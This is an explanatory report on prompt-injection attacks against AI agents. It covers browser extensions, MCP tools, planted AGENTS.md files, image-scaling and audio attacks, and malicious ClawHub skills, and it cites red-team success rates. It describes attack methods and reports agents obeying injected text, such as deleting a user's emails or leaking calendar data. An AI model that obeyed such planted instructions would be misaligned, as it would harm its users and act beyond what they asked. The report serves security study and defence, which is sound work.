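| Sandbox | What the call requests | Result required for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Off | The fake credential | The tool's reply reveals it |
| On | A file the tool may use | The tool works normally |
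| On | The fake credential | The tool's reply does not reveal it |

The 150 confirmed cases passed all three tests, although 14 relied on other signs of a breach, such as a changed file. In 144 cases, an ordinary file path was enough to trigger the flaw. In 38 cases, the request bypassed the tool's existing check on file paths. The researchers reported 13 findings to developers, including two in Anthropic's Git server, both of which Anthropic has fixed.

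Huang and colleagues conclude that sandboxes reliably contain these flaws without disrupting normal use. Their tests can't quite establish that, because the researchers counted a case among the 150 only if the sandbox contained it. The tests do show that a suitable limit exists for many different tools. The researchers did not measure how accurately they had inferred each tool's proper limits. They also assumed that the agent would make the harmful call, so the 150 cases show flaws in the servers but not the chance of a successful attack, which also depends on the model.

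The MCP specification leaves it to servers and hosts to limit each tool's file access. Huang and colleagues propose that every tool declare which files it needs to read or change. A host could show this declaration to the user before approval and then have the operating system enforce it.

### Whether narrow permissions defeat the purpose

Narrow permissions can remove the access that makes a plugin useful. In a 2026 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, quoted by TechRadar, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 29% to cloud storage and 20% to financial accounts. An email assistant that cannot read messages from strangers would miss many of the messages its user needs to answer. Sandboxes have a similar drawback. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them safe but high-maintenance, because each new ability needs its own settings.

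This objection is strongest when the task itself needs all three elements. A developer may want an agent to read customers' bug reports, find the fault in private code and publish a reply. Any rule that fully separates those steps leaves some of the work to the developer. The objection is much weaker when the access is broad only because that was easier to set up. In Invariant's demonstration, the user asked about the issues in a public game, and the agent could have answered without reading any private files.

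## Browser agents: instructions hidden in web pages

A GitHub token can be limited to one repository, but a browser session is harder to restrict. Once a user has logged in, a website usually accepts any action the user could take there. An agent in a browser extension works inside these sessions, so it has the user's rights on every site the user lets it visit. It also reads whatever those sites display, including text written by strangers.

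### How the extension acts for the user

Anthropic's extension, Claude for Chrome, began in August 2025 as a trial with 1,000 subscribers. Anthropic later renamed it Claude in Chrome and now offers it on every paid plan. The user types a request, and the extension then runs a version of the agent loop:

1. The extension gives the model the current page as text, as a screenshot or as both.
2. The model outputs a call, such as a click, some text for a form field or a new address to open.
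3. The extension carries out the call in the user's own browser.
4. The browser contacts the website and attaches the user's *cookies*, small pieces of data that tell the site who is logged in.
5. The page changes, and the extension gives the model the new version.

A website usually can't distinguish the agent's click from the user's. Much of the appeal of the Claude in Chrome extension is that the site's developers don't have to build a tool for the agent and the user doesn't have to link an account. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) recommends the extension for internal dashboards, old business systems and suppliers' portals, which often have no connector. The early MCP server for Puppeteer, since abandoned, also let agents control a browser.

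This convenience removes the limits that other plugins can place on an agent's actions. An MCP server for a mailbox might offer only a search tool, and the user might authorise only reading. In the browser, the same agent has access to the full mail page and can also send, forward and delete messages.

### Why the separation between sites does not restrain an agent

Since the 1990s, browsers have enforced the *same-origin policy*, which prevents a script on one site from reading a page from another site, even if both are open in the same browser. Without this policy, any page could copy the user's email from another tab.

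The browser's same-origin policy restricts code inside a page, but the agent reads pages through an extension that the user has allowed to see them. Suppose a stranger's comment on a forum contains instructions for the model. The agent reads the comment, opens the user's mailbox, copies a message and types it into a form on a third site. The browser treats each step as an ordinary visit by a logged-in user, so it does not block it. The WebPilot and Zapier chain also carried instructions in from a web page and private data out, but it needed those two plugins, whereas an attack on a browser agent can use almost any pair of sites.

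In 2025, Brave reported a case of this kind in Comet, a competing browser with a built-in agent from the search company Perplexity. According to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, injected text could instruct Comet to start password recovery for the user's Gmail account, and Perplexity's first fix did not fully work. Password recovery is an attractive target because many services email the reset link or code, so an agent that can open both the login page and the mailbox could complete the whole process.

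Anthropic's extension restores some of the separation by letting the user grant or revoke permissions for individual sites. This helps if the user keeps the list short, but not when the task combines private and public pages, such as checking an email against a supplier's website. A mailbox alone can also supply both the private data and the hostile text, as in the attack on Manus.

### Anthropic's first test

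Before the trial, Anthropic attacked its own extension with 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. Its post, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, reports that the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. The version without them probably still had some protection, since the post's chart caption describes it as having only "previous safety mitigations".

In one successful attack, an email that looked like a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said that no further confirmation was necessary. While processing the inbox, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking the user. With the new safeguards, it identified the message as probable phishing and did not act on it.

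Anthropic used several safeguards together:

- The user chose which sites Claude could access.
- Claude asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data.
- Standing instructions told the model how to handle sensitive data and requests for sensitive actions.
- The extension blocked some categories of site, including financial services.
- Classifiers, which Anthropic had only begun to test, looked for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data.

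Anthropic ran all the tests in an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude asked for confirmation far less often. The 11.2% therefore leaves out most of the protection an attentive user would add. Willison (2025) notes that Anthropic did not recommend this mode, but still calls 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and struggles to imagine when it would be wise to release such an agent without completely reliable protection. His objection is more relevant now that the extension approves actions automatically by default. The studies of approval fatigue also suggest that manual confirmation would have caught only some of the attacks.

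Anthropic ran a smaller test with four kinds of attack specific to browsers. The hostile text was in places that people rarely or never see, such as invisible form fields and the page's URL and tab title. The safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0%. But these types of attack were already known, and Anthropic had designed some of the safeguards with such attacks in mind.

### Later models and harder attacks

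Anthropic has since changed the attacks and how it counts successes. The table lists its main browser results in order. The 2026 figures are for models that reason step by step before acting.

| Date | Attacks | Model | Without the added safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
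| July 2026 | Attacks by professional testers, 10 attempts in each of 129 environments | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Same | Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| July 2026 | Same | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| July 2026 | Same | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

The later test used stronger attacks, so the increase in the column without safeguards between November 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8 doesn't show that Claude became almost four times as vulnerable. In November, software tried and combined techniques that were already known to work. For the later test, Anthropic collected attacks from professional red-teamers, people who are paid to play the attacker.

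Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5 differed about twelvefold between the two tests. According to its November post, attacks on the model with the latest safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time. When Anthropic later tried the red-teamers' attacks on Opus 4.5, they succeeded 16.7% of the time with the best safeguards of November 2025 and 17.6% without them, so the safeguards hardly helped against these attacks.

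The attacks may not account for the whole difference, because Anthropic had also turned on step-by-step reasoning, replaced the model that graded the results, and run the later tests in Claude Cowork. The November rates and the later 17.6% all count only attacks that the model encountered, so tasks that the agent finished without opening the hostile page do not explain the gap.

A perfect score on an old test is therefore weak evidence. Anthropic retired the evaluation it first developed for the 2025 trial because none of the attacks in it succeeded any longer against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the extra safeguards. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's summary of an earlier system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), lists one success in 148 for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. On the July 2026 test, almost 30% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded.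 These are different models, but the harder test is a more likely explanation for the increase than a sharp drop in resistance.

Comparisons within one test are much more reliable. In Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5 under the same conditions. Sonnet 5 had an even lower rate, although Anthropic markets Opus and Mythos as its more capable models. Reasoning made Opus 4.8 easier to attack (31.5%, against 17.8% without it) but made little difference to Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. As with poisoned tool descriptions, neither capability nor reasoning reliably predicts which model will resist attacks.

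### What the later safeguards add

The protection in the last column combines two checks, and an attack has to get past both. A *probe*, a detector that Anthropic trains to recognise injections, scans each page or email the agent opens. If it finds a likely attack, it warns the model to treat the content with suspicion. The classifier from Claude Code's auto mode then blocks the model's next action if that action does not match the user's original request.

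The second check matters most when the first one fails. A request in a supplier's email to forward the mailbox may look routine, but if the user asked only for draft replies, forwarding is still outside the task. The classifier has more trouble when the user did request the action but a detail has been changed, such as the account number on a payment.

With both checks on, none of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but its true rate may not be zero. If the 129 environments were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, a result of 0 out of 129 would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 2.3% of such environments being vulnerable. Anthropic also collected these attacks, and future attackers may use different ones. Anthropic reports that 0.3% of attacks still succeeded against Fable 5 with both checks on. It reviewed these by hand and rated them all low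 severity.

The 0.08% figure for Opus 4.8 comes from one success in 1,290 attempts. Anthropic's help page for users gives the rate as "less than 0.08%", which sounds more precise than one success can justify.

Anthropic designed these tests and ran them on its own products. It took reasonable precautions by keeping the 129 environments out of training and using a program to check whether each attack had worked. But the results would be more convincing if an outside group had repeated the tests on the extension itself.

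Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November, so the models behind the July figures are no longer the company's newest.

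### Whether companies expect a complete solution

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats the result of 0 out of 129 as a possible breakthrough. The same article notes that OpenAI, whose Atlas browser has ChatGPT built in, admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. If OpenAI is right, it will have to keep hardening Atlas as new attacks follow each round of defences. Its later Lockdown Mode is consistent with this view, because it limits what an agent can send out even after an injection has succeeded.

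Anthropic's statements are closer to OpenAI's position than to the headline. Anthropic wrote when it reported the 1.4% rate that even 1% "represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune. It still called prompt injection a moving target after its much better results in 2026. The two companies seem to differ more in what they have measured and published than in what they expect.

A test built by the security firm Gray Swan, British and American government institutes and several AI companies allows a rough comparison of their models. It uses 1,130 attacks from a public competition. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covers coding, general computer use and other tools, so it does not measure Atlas or Comet, and Anthropic chose which results to publish. Still, the gap is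 wide, and the comparison may have favored OpenAI's models, because Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards while the public versions of its competitors' models may have had some.

### What a small success rate means over many attempts

A browser agent may meet many hostile pages, so the chance that a single attack works understates the danger. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

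1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Cutting the attack success rate tenfold thus gives the user about ten times as many encounters before the risk reaches the same level. In this formula *n* counts only the hostile pages that the agent reads. Most web pages contain no attack, so someone who visits 100 ordinary pages does not face a 1% risk 100 times. An agent that handles email from the public is more exposed, because an attacker can keep sending messages to the same address.

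The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Real attempts share a model, a set of safeguards and often much of their wording, so an attack that has worked once will probably work again, and one that has failed may keep failing. For example, if attacks always succeed in half of a test's scenarios and never succeed in the other half, the average success rate is 50%. The formula then predicts almost certain success within ten attempts, but an attacker in one of the resistant scenarios will fail however often they try.

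Published results show the same pattern. In the table, the formula's prediction starts from the measured rate for one attempt.

| Model and test | Rate for one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted chance of a success | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% (81 of 129) |
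| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% (11 of 129) |

The first two rows use figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula's estimate is fairly close at ten attempts but far too high at 100. The browser results for Opus 5 without safeguards show why, since the about 48 successful attempts (3.70%) all fell in 11 of the 129 environments. Roughly four in ten attempts worked in those 11.

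So the formula overstates how often a persistent attacker will succeed in a typical scenario. But the average rate of 3.70% is far too low an estimate of the risk for someone whose work resembles one of the 11 weak environments.

VentureBeat also reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface instead of the browser extension. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two figures equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later test of this kind used 14 scenarios, so they probably show how many scenarios the attacker broke at least once. If so, the safeguards prevented every attack in only three more scenarios than the model did alone.

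How far these tests apply to ordinary use also depends on how freely attackers can practise. An attacker who can watch the agent's responses may improve each attempt, which raises the later success rates. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually can't practise against the exact system they want to break, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points are reasonable for an attack on one well-guarded company, but they apply less to widely sold products, since anyone can buy a subscription and practise on their own account.

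An attacker can also post one page and wait for many agents to read it. If 10,000 agents read it and the attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, the attacker can expect about ten successes. This average holds even if the outcomes are correlated, but the actual number may be much higher or lower, because a page that works on one agent may work on many others that use the same model.

### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

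A web page may be able to affect an agent that never visits it. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported finding a hostile instruction file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer (TechRadar, *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*). Developers use files with this name to give coding agents standing instructions for a project, such as how to run its tests.

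The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it directed the agent to install malware and send out *session tokens*, the secret strings that keep a user logged in to a service. The malware, an npm package called function-color, had been built about two years earlier for another campaign and had gone unnoticed since. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

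The researchers could not establish how the file had reached the folder. They assume that a compromised website saved it there, because a site can make a browser download some types of file without asking the user. That would explain the location, but the evidence described by TechRadar does not rule out other routes. The proposed attack would run in this order:

1. The user visits a compromised website, and the browser saves the file in the Downloads folder.
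2. Later, the user starts a coding agent in that folder, perhaps to work on another downloaded file.
3. The agent's host finds AGENTS.md and loads it as instructions for the current project.
4. The agent installs the package, and the attacker's code runs with the user's rights.

Forever Security reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. TechRadar gives no success rate or number of trials, so the reproduction shows only that the attack can work on both agents.

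In the browser tests, the hostile text arrived as page content, and the attacker had to make the model treat it as a command. Hostile text in an instruction file has an advantage because the host loads the file to guide the agent. Google Cloud points out that such files can influence which tools an agent uses, which files it trusts and what it does automatically. The hostile text does not need to contain program code, so a scanner that looks for harmful code may miss it, as with skill files.

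Forever Security is rather lenient in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because their agents follow these files by design. A host could refuse to load instruction files from the Downloads folder, or show the user any new file and ask before using it. The second option would depend on the user's attention, but the host would ask only once per file, not at every step.

For now, the researchers advise users not to start agents in the Downloads folder and to keep approval prompts and sandboxes on. They also recommend checking the agent's settings for a changed service address or an unfamiliar proxy, since either could send the agent's traffic through an attacker's server. Anyone who finds such a change should assume the session token has leaked and replace it. The same advice applies to code from strangers, because a copied repository can contain its own AGENTS.md, which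 allows the attack to work without a website secretly saving a file.

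## Images, screens and sound as a way in

Attackers can also reach a model through the screenshots that browser agents take and the pictures or recordings that other plugins, such as SceneX, pass to it. They can use these inputs in three ways:

| Method | What a person notices | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Readable words, if anyone looks | The same words |
| Text revealed by processing | An ordinary picture | Words that appear or become legible when software resizes or reads the picture |
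| Computed changes | An ordinary picture or recording, perhaps slightly distorted | No extra words, but a signal that makes the attacker's chosen output likely |

### A picture that changes when it shrinks

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes a harmless-looking picture that made an agent send out a user's calendar data. The attack depends on the fact that many hosts routinely shrink large pictures before passing them to the model, so the model receives a smaller version than the one the user sees.

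Shrinking replaces many pixels with a few. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest. This invented example reduces a 9 × 9 picture to 3 × 3 by keeping the middle pixel of each 3 × 3 block:

```
Original                After shrinking

. . . . . . . . .       # # #
. # . . # . . # .       . # .
. . . . . . . . .       . # .
. . . . . . . . .
. . . . # . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
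. . . . . . . . .
. . . . # . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
```

In the original, 5 of the 81 pixels are dark (6%) and look like scattered specks. After shrinking, 5 of the 9 remaining pixels are dark (56%) and form the letter T. The specks would be harder to notice in a large photograph, where the software might keep only one pixel in a hundred.

If the software averaged each block instead, the dark parts of the T would come out pale grey, only 11% of the way from white to black. Common methods fall between these two. Bicubic interpolation, for example, calculates each new pixel from 16 neighbouring ones but gives some of them much more weight, so an attacker can alter those and leave the others alone. Trail of Bits made its changes in the dark areas of a decoy picture, where they had little contrast at full size. Products shrink pictures in different ways, so the researchers first sent test patterns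 through each product to identify its method. TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* traces the general idea to a 2020 paper from TU Braunschweig, a German university.

The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, with an MCP server from Zapier, whose ChatGPT plugin Rehberger had used in 2023. When the user uploaded the picture, Gemini CLI did not show a preview of the smaller version. The model followed the text that appeared in that version and called Zapier's tools, which sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. Gemini CLI did not ask for confirmation because Zapier's default configuration marked the server as trusted.

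Trail of Bits also made image-scaling attacks work on these products:

- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through a separate command-line program
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's site for developers
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

The post gives no success rates and describes the data theft in detail only for Gemini CLI. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original picture, so even a careful user would have inspected the wrong version.

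According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary on a news service for investors, Google did not regard this as a vulnerability in its default configuration, because the user first had to override a safety setting. This account is second-hand, and Trail of Bits' post does not include a response from Google or Genspark. Google's reported position is compatible with Trail of Bits' account, since the unsafe setting was a default in Zapier's configuration and not in Gemini CLI. But a user who followed Zapier's setup might not have realised that it switched off confirmation.

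The researchers recommend that hosts limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. A host that alters a picture should show the user the version the model will receive, even in a command-line program. In the example above, this preview would reveal the T. It would help less when an agent collects pictures from web pages by itself, since there may be nobody to check the preview.

Trail of Bits considers it more important that text in an image never trigger a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. A confirmation request would have interrupted the calendar theft, although evidence on approval fatigue suggests some users would have approved the call anyway. A later talk on the same work, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), extends the argument to other processing steps, including audio conversion.

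### Faint text in a screenshot

Text can also be full size but too faint for people to notice. In October 2025, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave, described such an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser. They hid instructions in a picture on a web page as pale blue text on a yellow background. When the user took a screenshot of the page and asked Comet about it, the software extracted the words and passed them to the model without separating them from the user's question. The instructions could then direct the agent to use its browser tools.

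Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet used optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of text into characters, but they could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public. The attack works only if the user takes a screenshot of the hostile page, so attackers have fewer opportunities than with text that the agent reads on every visit. The post gives no success rate, and Brave competes with Comet. Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. Its timeline shows no reply from Perplexity.

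### Visible instructions on the screen

An attacker doesn't need to hide the text if nobody is watching the agent. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 306 cases on working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email program. In each case the user gave the agent a harmless task, such as finding the cheapest pair of glasses, and left it to work alone. The agent then came across a pop-up advertisement, chat message or email with instructions to leak private data, to do something else without permission, such as deleting a file, or both.

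The researchers tested two kinds of agent. Computer-use agents ran on Anthropic's software, worked from screenshots and had full access to a test machine. Browser-use agents ran on an open-source program and could act only on the web. Three language models judged each run by majority vote. Their verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time on whether the agent had attempted the attack and 95% of the time on whether it had completed it. The table shows how often some of the agents completed the attack.

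| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Computer-use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Browser-use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Browser-use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Browser-use, GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

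Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's built-in defences for the computer-use agents' lower rates. That may be partly right, but the two kinds of agent faced different test cases, and Sonnet 3.7 did worse on Messenger with the defences than without them. However, Messenger accounted for only about 23 of the 306 cases, so its rates are the least certain.

The browser-use results are weaker evidence about images, because the hostile words were also in the pages' HTML and the agents could have read them as text. The results for computer-use agents show more clearly that words on the screen are enough for an attack.

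How often the agent attempted the attacker's task depended heavily on what the user had asked it to do. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted it in 97% of cases when replying to emails, compared with 17% when summarising them. An instruction to send something looks more natural when the agent is already writing replies. A warning in the agent's standing instructions had no consistent effect, lowering the rates for some combinations of model and site and raising them for others.

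All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the browser tests described earlier suggest that some newer models resist injections much better. The benchmark still shows that an attack may need no technical skill beyond writing a convincing pop-up or email.

### Pictures computed to steer the model

A picture can also steer a model without containing any words. The attacker starts with an ordinary picture and a copy of the model, and chooses an output, such as a particular tool call. Software then calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the probability of that output, makes the changes that raise it, and repeats this many times. Researchers call the altered picture an *adversarial example*. An attack is *white-box* if the attacker can inspect the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and *black-box* if the attacker can only send inputs and observe the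 replies.

*Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used this method to make a model call tools. According to Chinese-language notes published under the same title, the researchers attacked LLaMA Adapter, an open model, and succeeded in about 98% of cases. Examples include deleting calendar events, leaking private conversations and booking hotels. The attack also worked when the user's question had nothing to do with the picture.

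Later work extended the method to newer open models. In one example from *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025), a model first described a picture as boiling pasta with garlic and tomatoes, then, after pixel changes too small to see, as friends gathered around a pizza.

*Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes an attack that uses a picture to affect the model's answers later in a conversation. The model answers normally until the user raises a topic the attacker chose, such as investments, and then gives the attacker's advice. This still worked in conversations of more than 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The attacker can test many pictures and publish only those that work. These attacks change what the model tells the user but do not make it call tools.

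The main practical question is whether such pictures work on models that the attacker can't inspect. The pictures for the delayed attack were computed on Qwen3-VL and then tested on two other models, Qwen-SEA-LION and QoQ-Med3. Both appear to be adapted versions of Qwen, so the tests give little evidence about whether the pictures would work on unrelated commercial models.

*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) describes a black-box alternative. An attacking model, Claude Opus 4.6, learns from examples of successful and failed attacks, while a judge scores each attempt from 1 to 10. In one test, an attack counts as successful only if the target calls the exact tool with the exact parameters the attacker chose. Another test uses OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines.

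### Recordings with hidden effects

Some newer models take in sound directly instead of receiving a transcript. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of tool calls triggered through audio. In this test, the attacker can alter a recording, such as a meeting or a piece of music, but does not know what the user will ask about it.

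Their method, AudioHijack, looks for an altered recording *x̂* that solves this problem, slightly simplified here:

minimise the average of *L*(*M*(*x̂*, *c*), *r*) over many instructions *c*, while ‖*x̂* − *x*‖ < *ε*

Here *x* is the original recording, and *M*(*x̂*, *c*) is the model's response to the altered recording *x̂* and a user's instruction *c*. The attacker chooses the response *r*, which may be a tool call. *L* measures how far the model is from producing *r*, and *ε* limits how much the recording may change. Because the method averages over 100 different instructions, the recording also works with instructions the attacker has not seen. The researchers also trained the recording to draw more of the model's attention than the user's words, and they shaped the changes to sound like a natural echo.

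The study tested 13 open models, three of which could use tools. For those three, the table shows how often 15-second recordings caused the intended tool calls when combined with instructions that were not used to compute the recordings. The figures are for recordings that first made the model write the request in plain words.

| Action | Ultravox | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
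| Search the web for a chosen phrase | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Download a chosen file | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| List calendar entries, then email them | 95% | 83% | 59% |

Voxtral Mini's rate in the last row is lower because it often prompted the user for confirmation before sending the email, which broke the chain.

Chen and colleagues then sent recordings to voice models that Microsoft and Mistral offer as online services. Recordings made using local copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini caused unauthorised tool calls in 58% and 65% of attempts, respectively, on the online versions. Recordings made for Voxtral Mini also worked 41% of the time on Voxtral Small, which processes sound with the same component but uses a different language model. An attacker can therefore sometimes use a freely available model to prepare an attack on a related commercial one.

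Chen and colleagues chose only recordings that had already worked on the local copies. A real attacker could do the same, but the success rates do not apply to a recording picked at random. The researchers also defined the tools themselves and did not test finished products such as phones or smart speakers. They acknowledge that recordings transfer poorly between unrelated families of models. They reported their findings to both companies, and the paper does not mention a reply from either.

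### What filters can catch

A text filter searches the text of a web page or email for suspicious instructions. It can't check an image or recording until other software extracts the words, because these files store colour values or sound levels instead of text.

OCR can recover visible text from a screenshot, but a filter must then distinguish attacks from legitimate requests, and an inbox is full of legitimate requests. In VPI-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.5 identified about two-thirds of the attacks on the BBC and Booking.com pages, but each of the two computer-use agents identified fewer than 16% of those in email.

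To detect image-scaling attacks, the host must run OCR on the smaller picture that the model will receive, because OCR on the original might find nothing. To detect faint text, the software must be able to read very low contrast. Comet's software evidently could, but this made the attack possible because Comet treated the extracted words as part of the user's question. Extracting text therefore helps only if the host checks the words or marks them as untrusted.

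OCR cannot detect computed changes to a picture's pixels, because they contain no words. A host could go further and give the model only the extracted text. That should remove the pixel changes, unless the attacker has also targeted the OCR software, but the agent would lose everything else in the picture, such as charts and page layout. Older voice assistants similarly turned speech into text first. Chen and colleagues explain that this loses information in the sound and adds delay.

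The researchers also tested several defences against their own recordings. A prompt that warned the model and gave examples of attacks lowered most success rates by less than 7 percentage points. When they asked the model to check its own response for injected commands, it caught 28% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of harmless recordings.

A detector that measured how the model divided its attention between the recording and the user's words did much better. It caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the attacker adjusted the recordings to draw less attention, the detector caught only 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. To use such a detector, a host would need access to the model's internal calculations, and commercial services do not normally provide that access.

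### Evidence of real attacks

The evidence for these methods comes mainly from researchers' own tests. Trail of Bits, Chaikin and Sahib, Cao and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues report no victims.

This does not rule out that criminals have used such methods. A company that investigates a leak could easily overlook an ordinary-looking picture, especially if its logs keep only text. But attackers also have simpler options. The hostile AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer was plain text, and its author did not need to work out how a host shrinks pictures. Image-scaling attacks have also become easier, because Trail of Bits has released Anamorpher, a free program for making and studying them.

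## Malicious skills on ClawHub and other registries

In early 2026, attackers published hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, a registry open to almost anyone. Most of these skills relied on plain written instructions, which shows that attackers can reach an agent without altered pictures or recordings.

### OpenClaw and ClawHub

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers as a personal assistant. Users connect it to their email, WhatsApp, calendars and notes, and add abilities by installing skills from its registry, ClawHub. According to The Hacker News, in early February 2026 anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill there.

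A skill can attack through its scripts, which run on the user's machine, or through its instruction file, which tells the agent what to do. Liu and colleagues found a calculator skill whose script gave an outsider remote control of the computer. They also found an email skill that needed no harmful script, because its instructions told the agent to blind-copy the attacker on the user's emails without asking or telling the user.

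The email skill had the same effect as the postmark-mcp package, but with the skill, the model adds the hidden recipient to the call. A user who reads the call before approving it could therefore notice the extra address.

A skill's instructions are also hard to monitor once an agent has loaded them. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), which summarises a paper by the security company Noma, explains that monitoring software can record what an agent sends to an MCP tool and what comes back. When an agent loads a skill, the software can record that the file entered the model's context, but can't reliably trace a later action, such as deleting a file, to a particular instruction.

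The two kinds of attack often overlap, since an instruction file can include steps for the agent or the user to download and run a program. In the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues studied, 84.2% of the harmful elements were in SKILL.md files and 8.5% were in scripts.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

Koi, which had exposed postmark-mcp, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Its researcher Oren Yomtov worked with his own OpenClaw agent and checked every finding himself. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, or 11.9% of the registry. Of these, 335 used nearly the same method, which Koi attributes to one campaign and calls ClawHavoc. It worked like this:

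1. The user chose a skill that looked useful, such as one for summarising YouTube videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet.
2. The skill's documentation claimed that another program had to be installed first.
3. On Windows, a link led to a password-protected archive, which automated antivirus checks could not open. On macOS, a link led to a web page with a command to paste into the terminal.
4. The macOS command was encoded, so its purpose was not obvious. It fetched a second script, which fetched and started the malware.
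5. The malware collected the user's passwords and other private data.

Koi identified the macOS malware as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, login keys, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program recorded keystrokes.

Many of the malicious skills targeted people likely to have money to steal. Koi counts 111 that posed as tools for cryptocurrency wallets and traders, and 34 that posed as tools for the betting site Polymarket. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line program, to catch users who mistyped its name.

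Six malicious skills fell outside the main campaign, ClawHavoc. Two were working Polymarket search tools, but an ordinary search opened a backdoor deep in their code. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address. The other three included instructions to install a fake login program. Koi counts these three separately, but their macOS command contacted the same server as ClawHavoc, so the same people may have been responsible.

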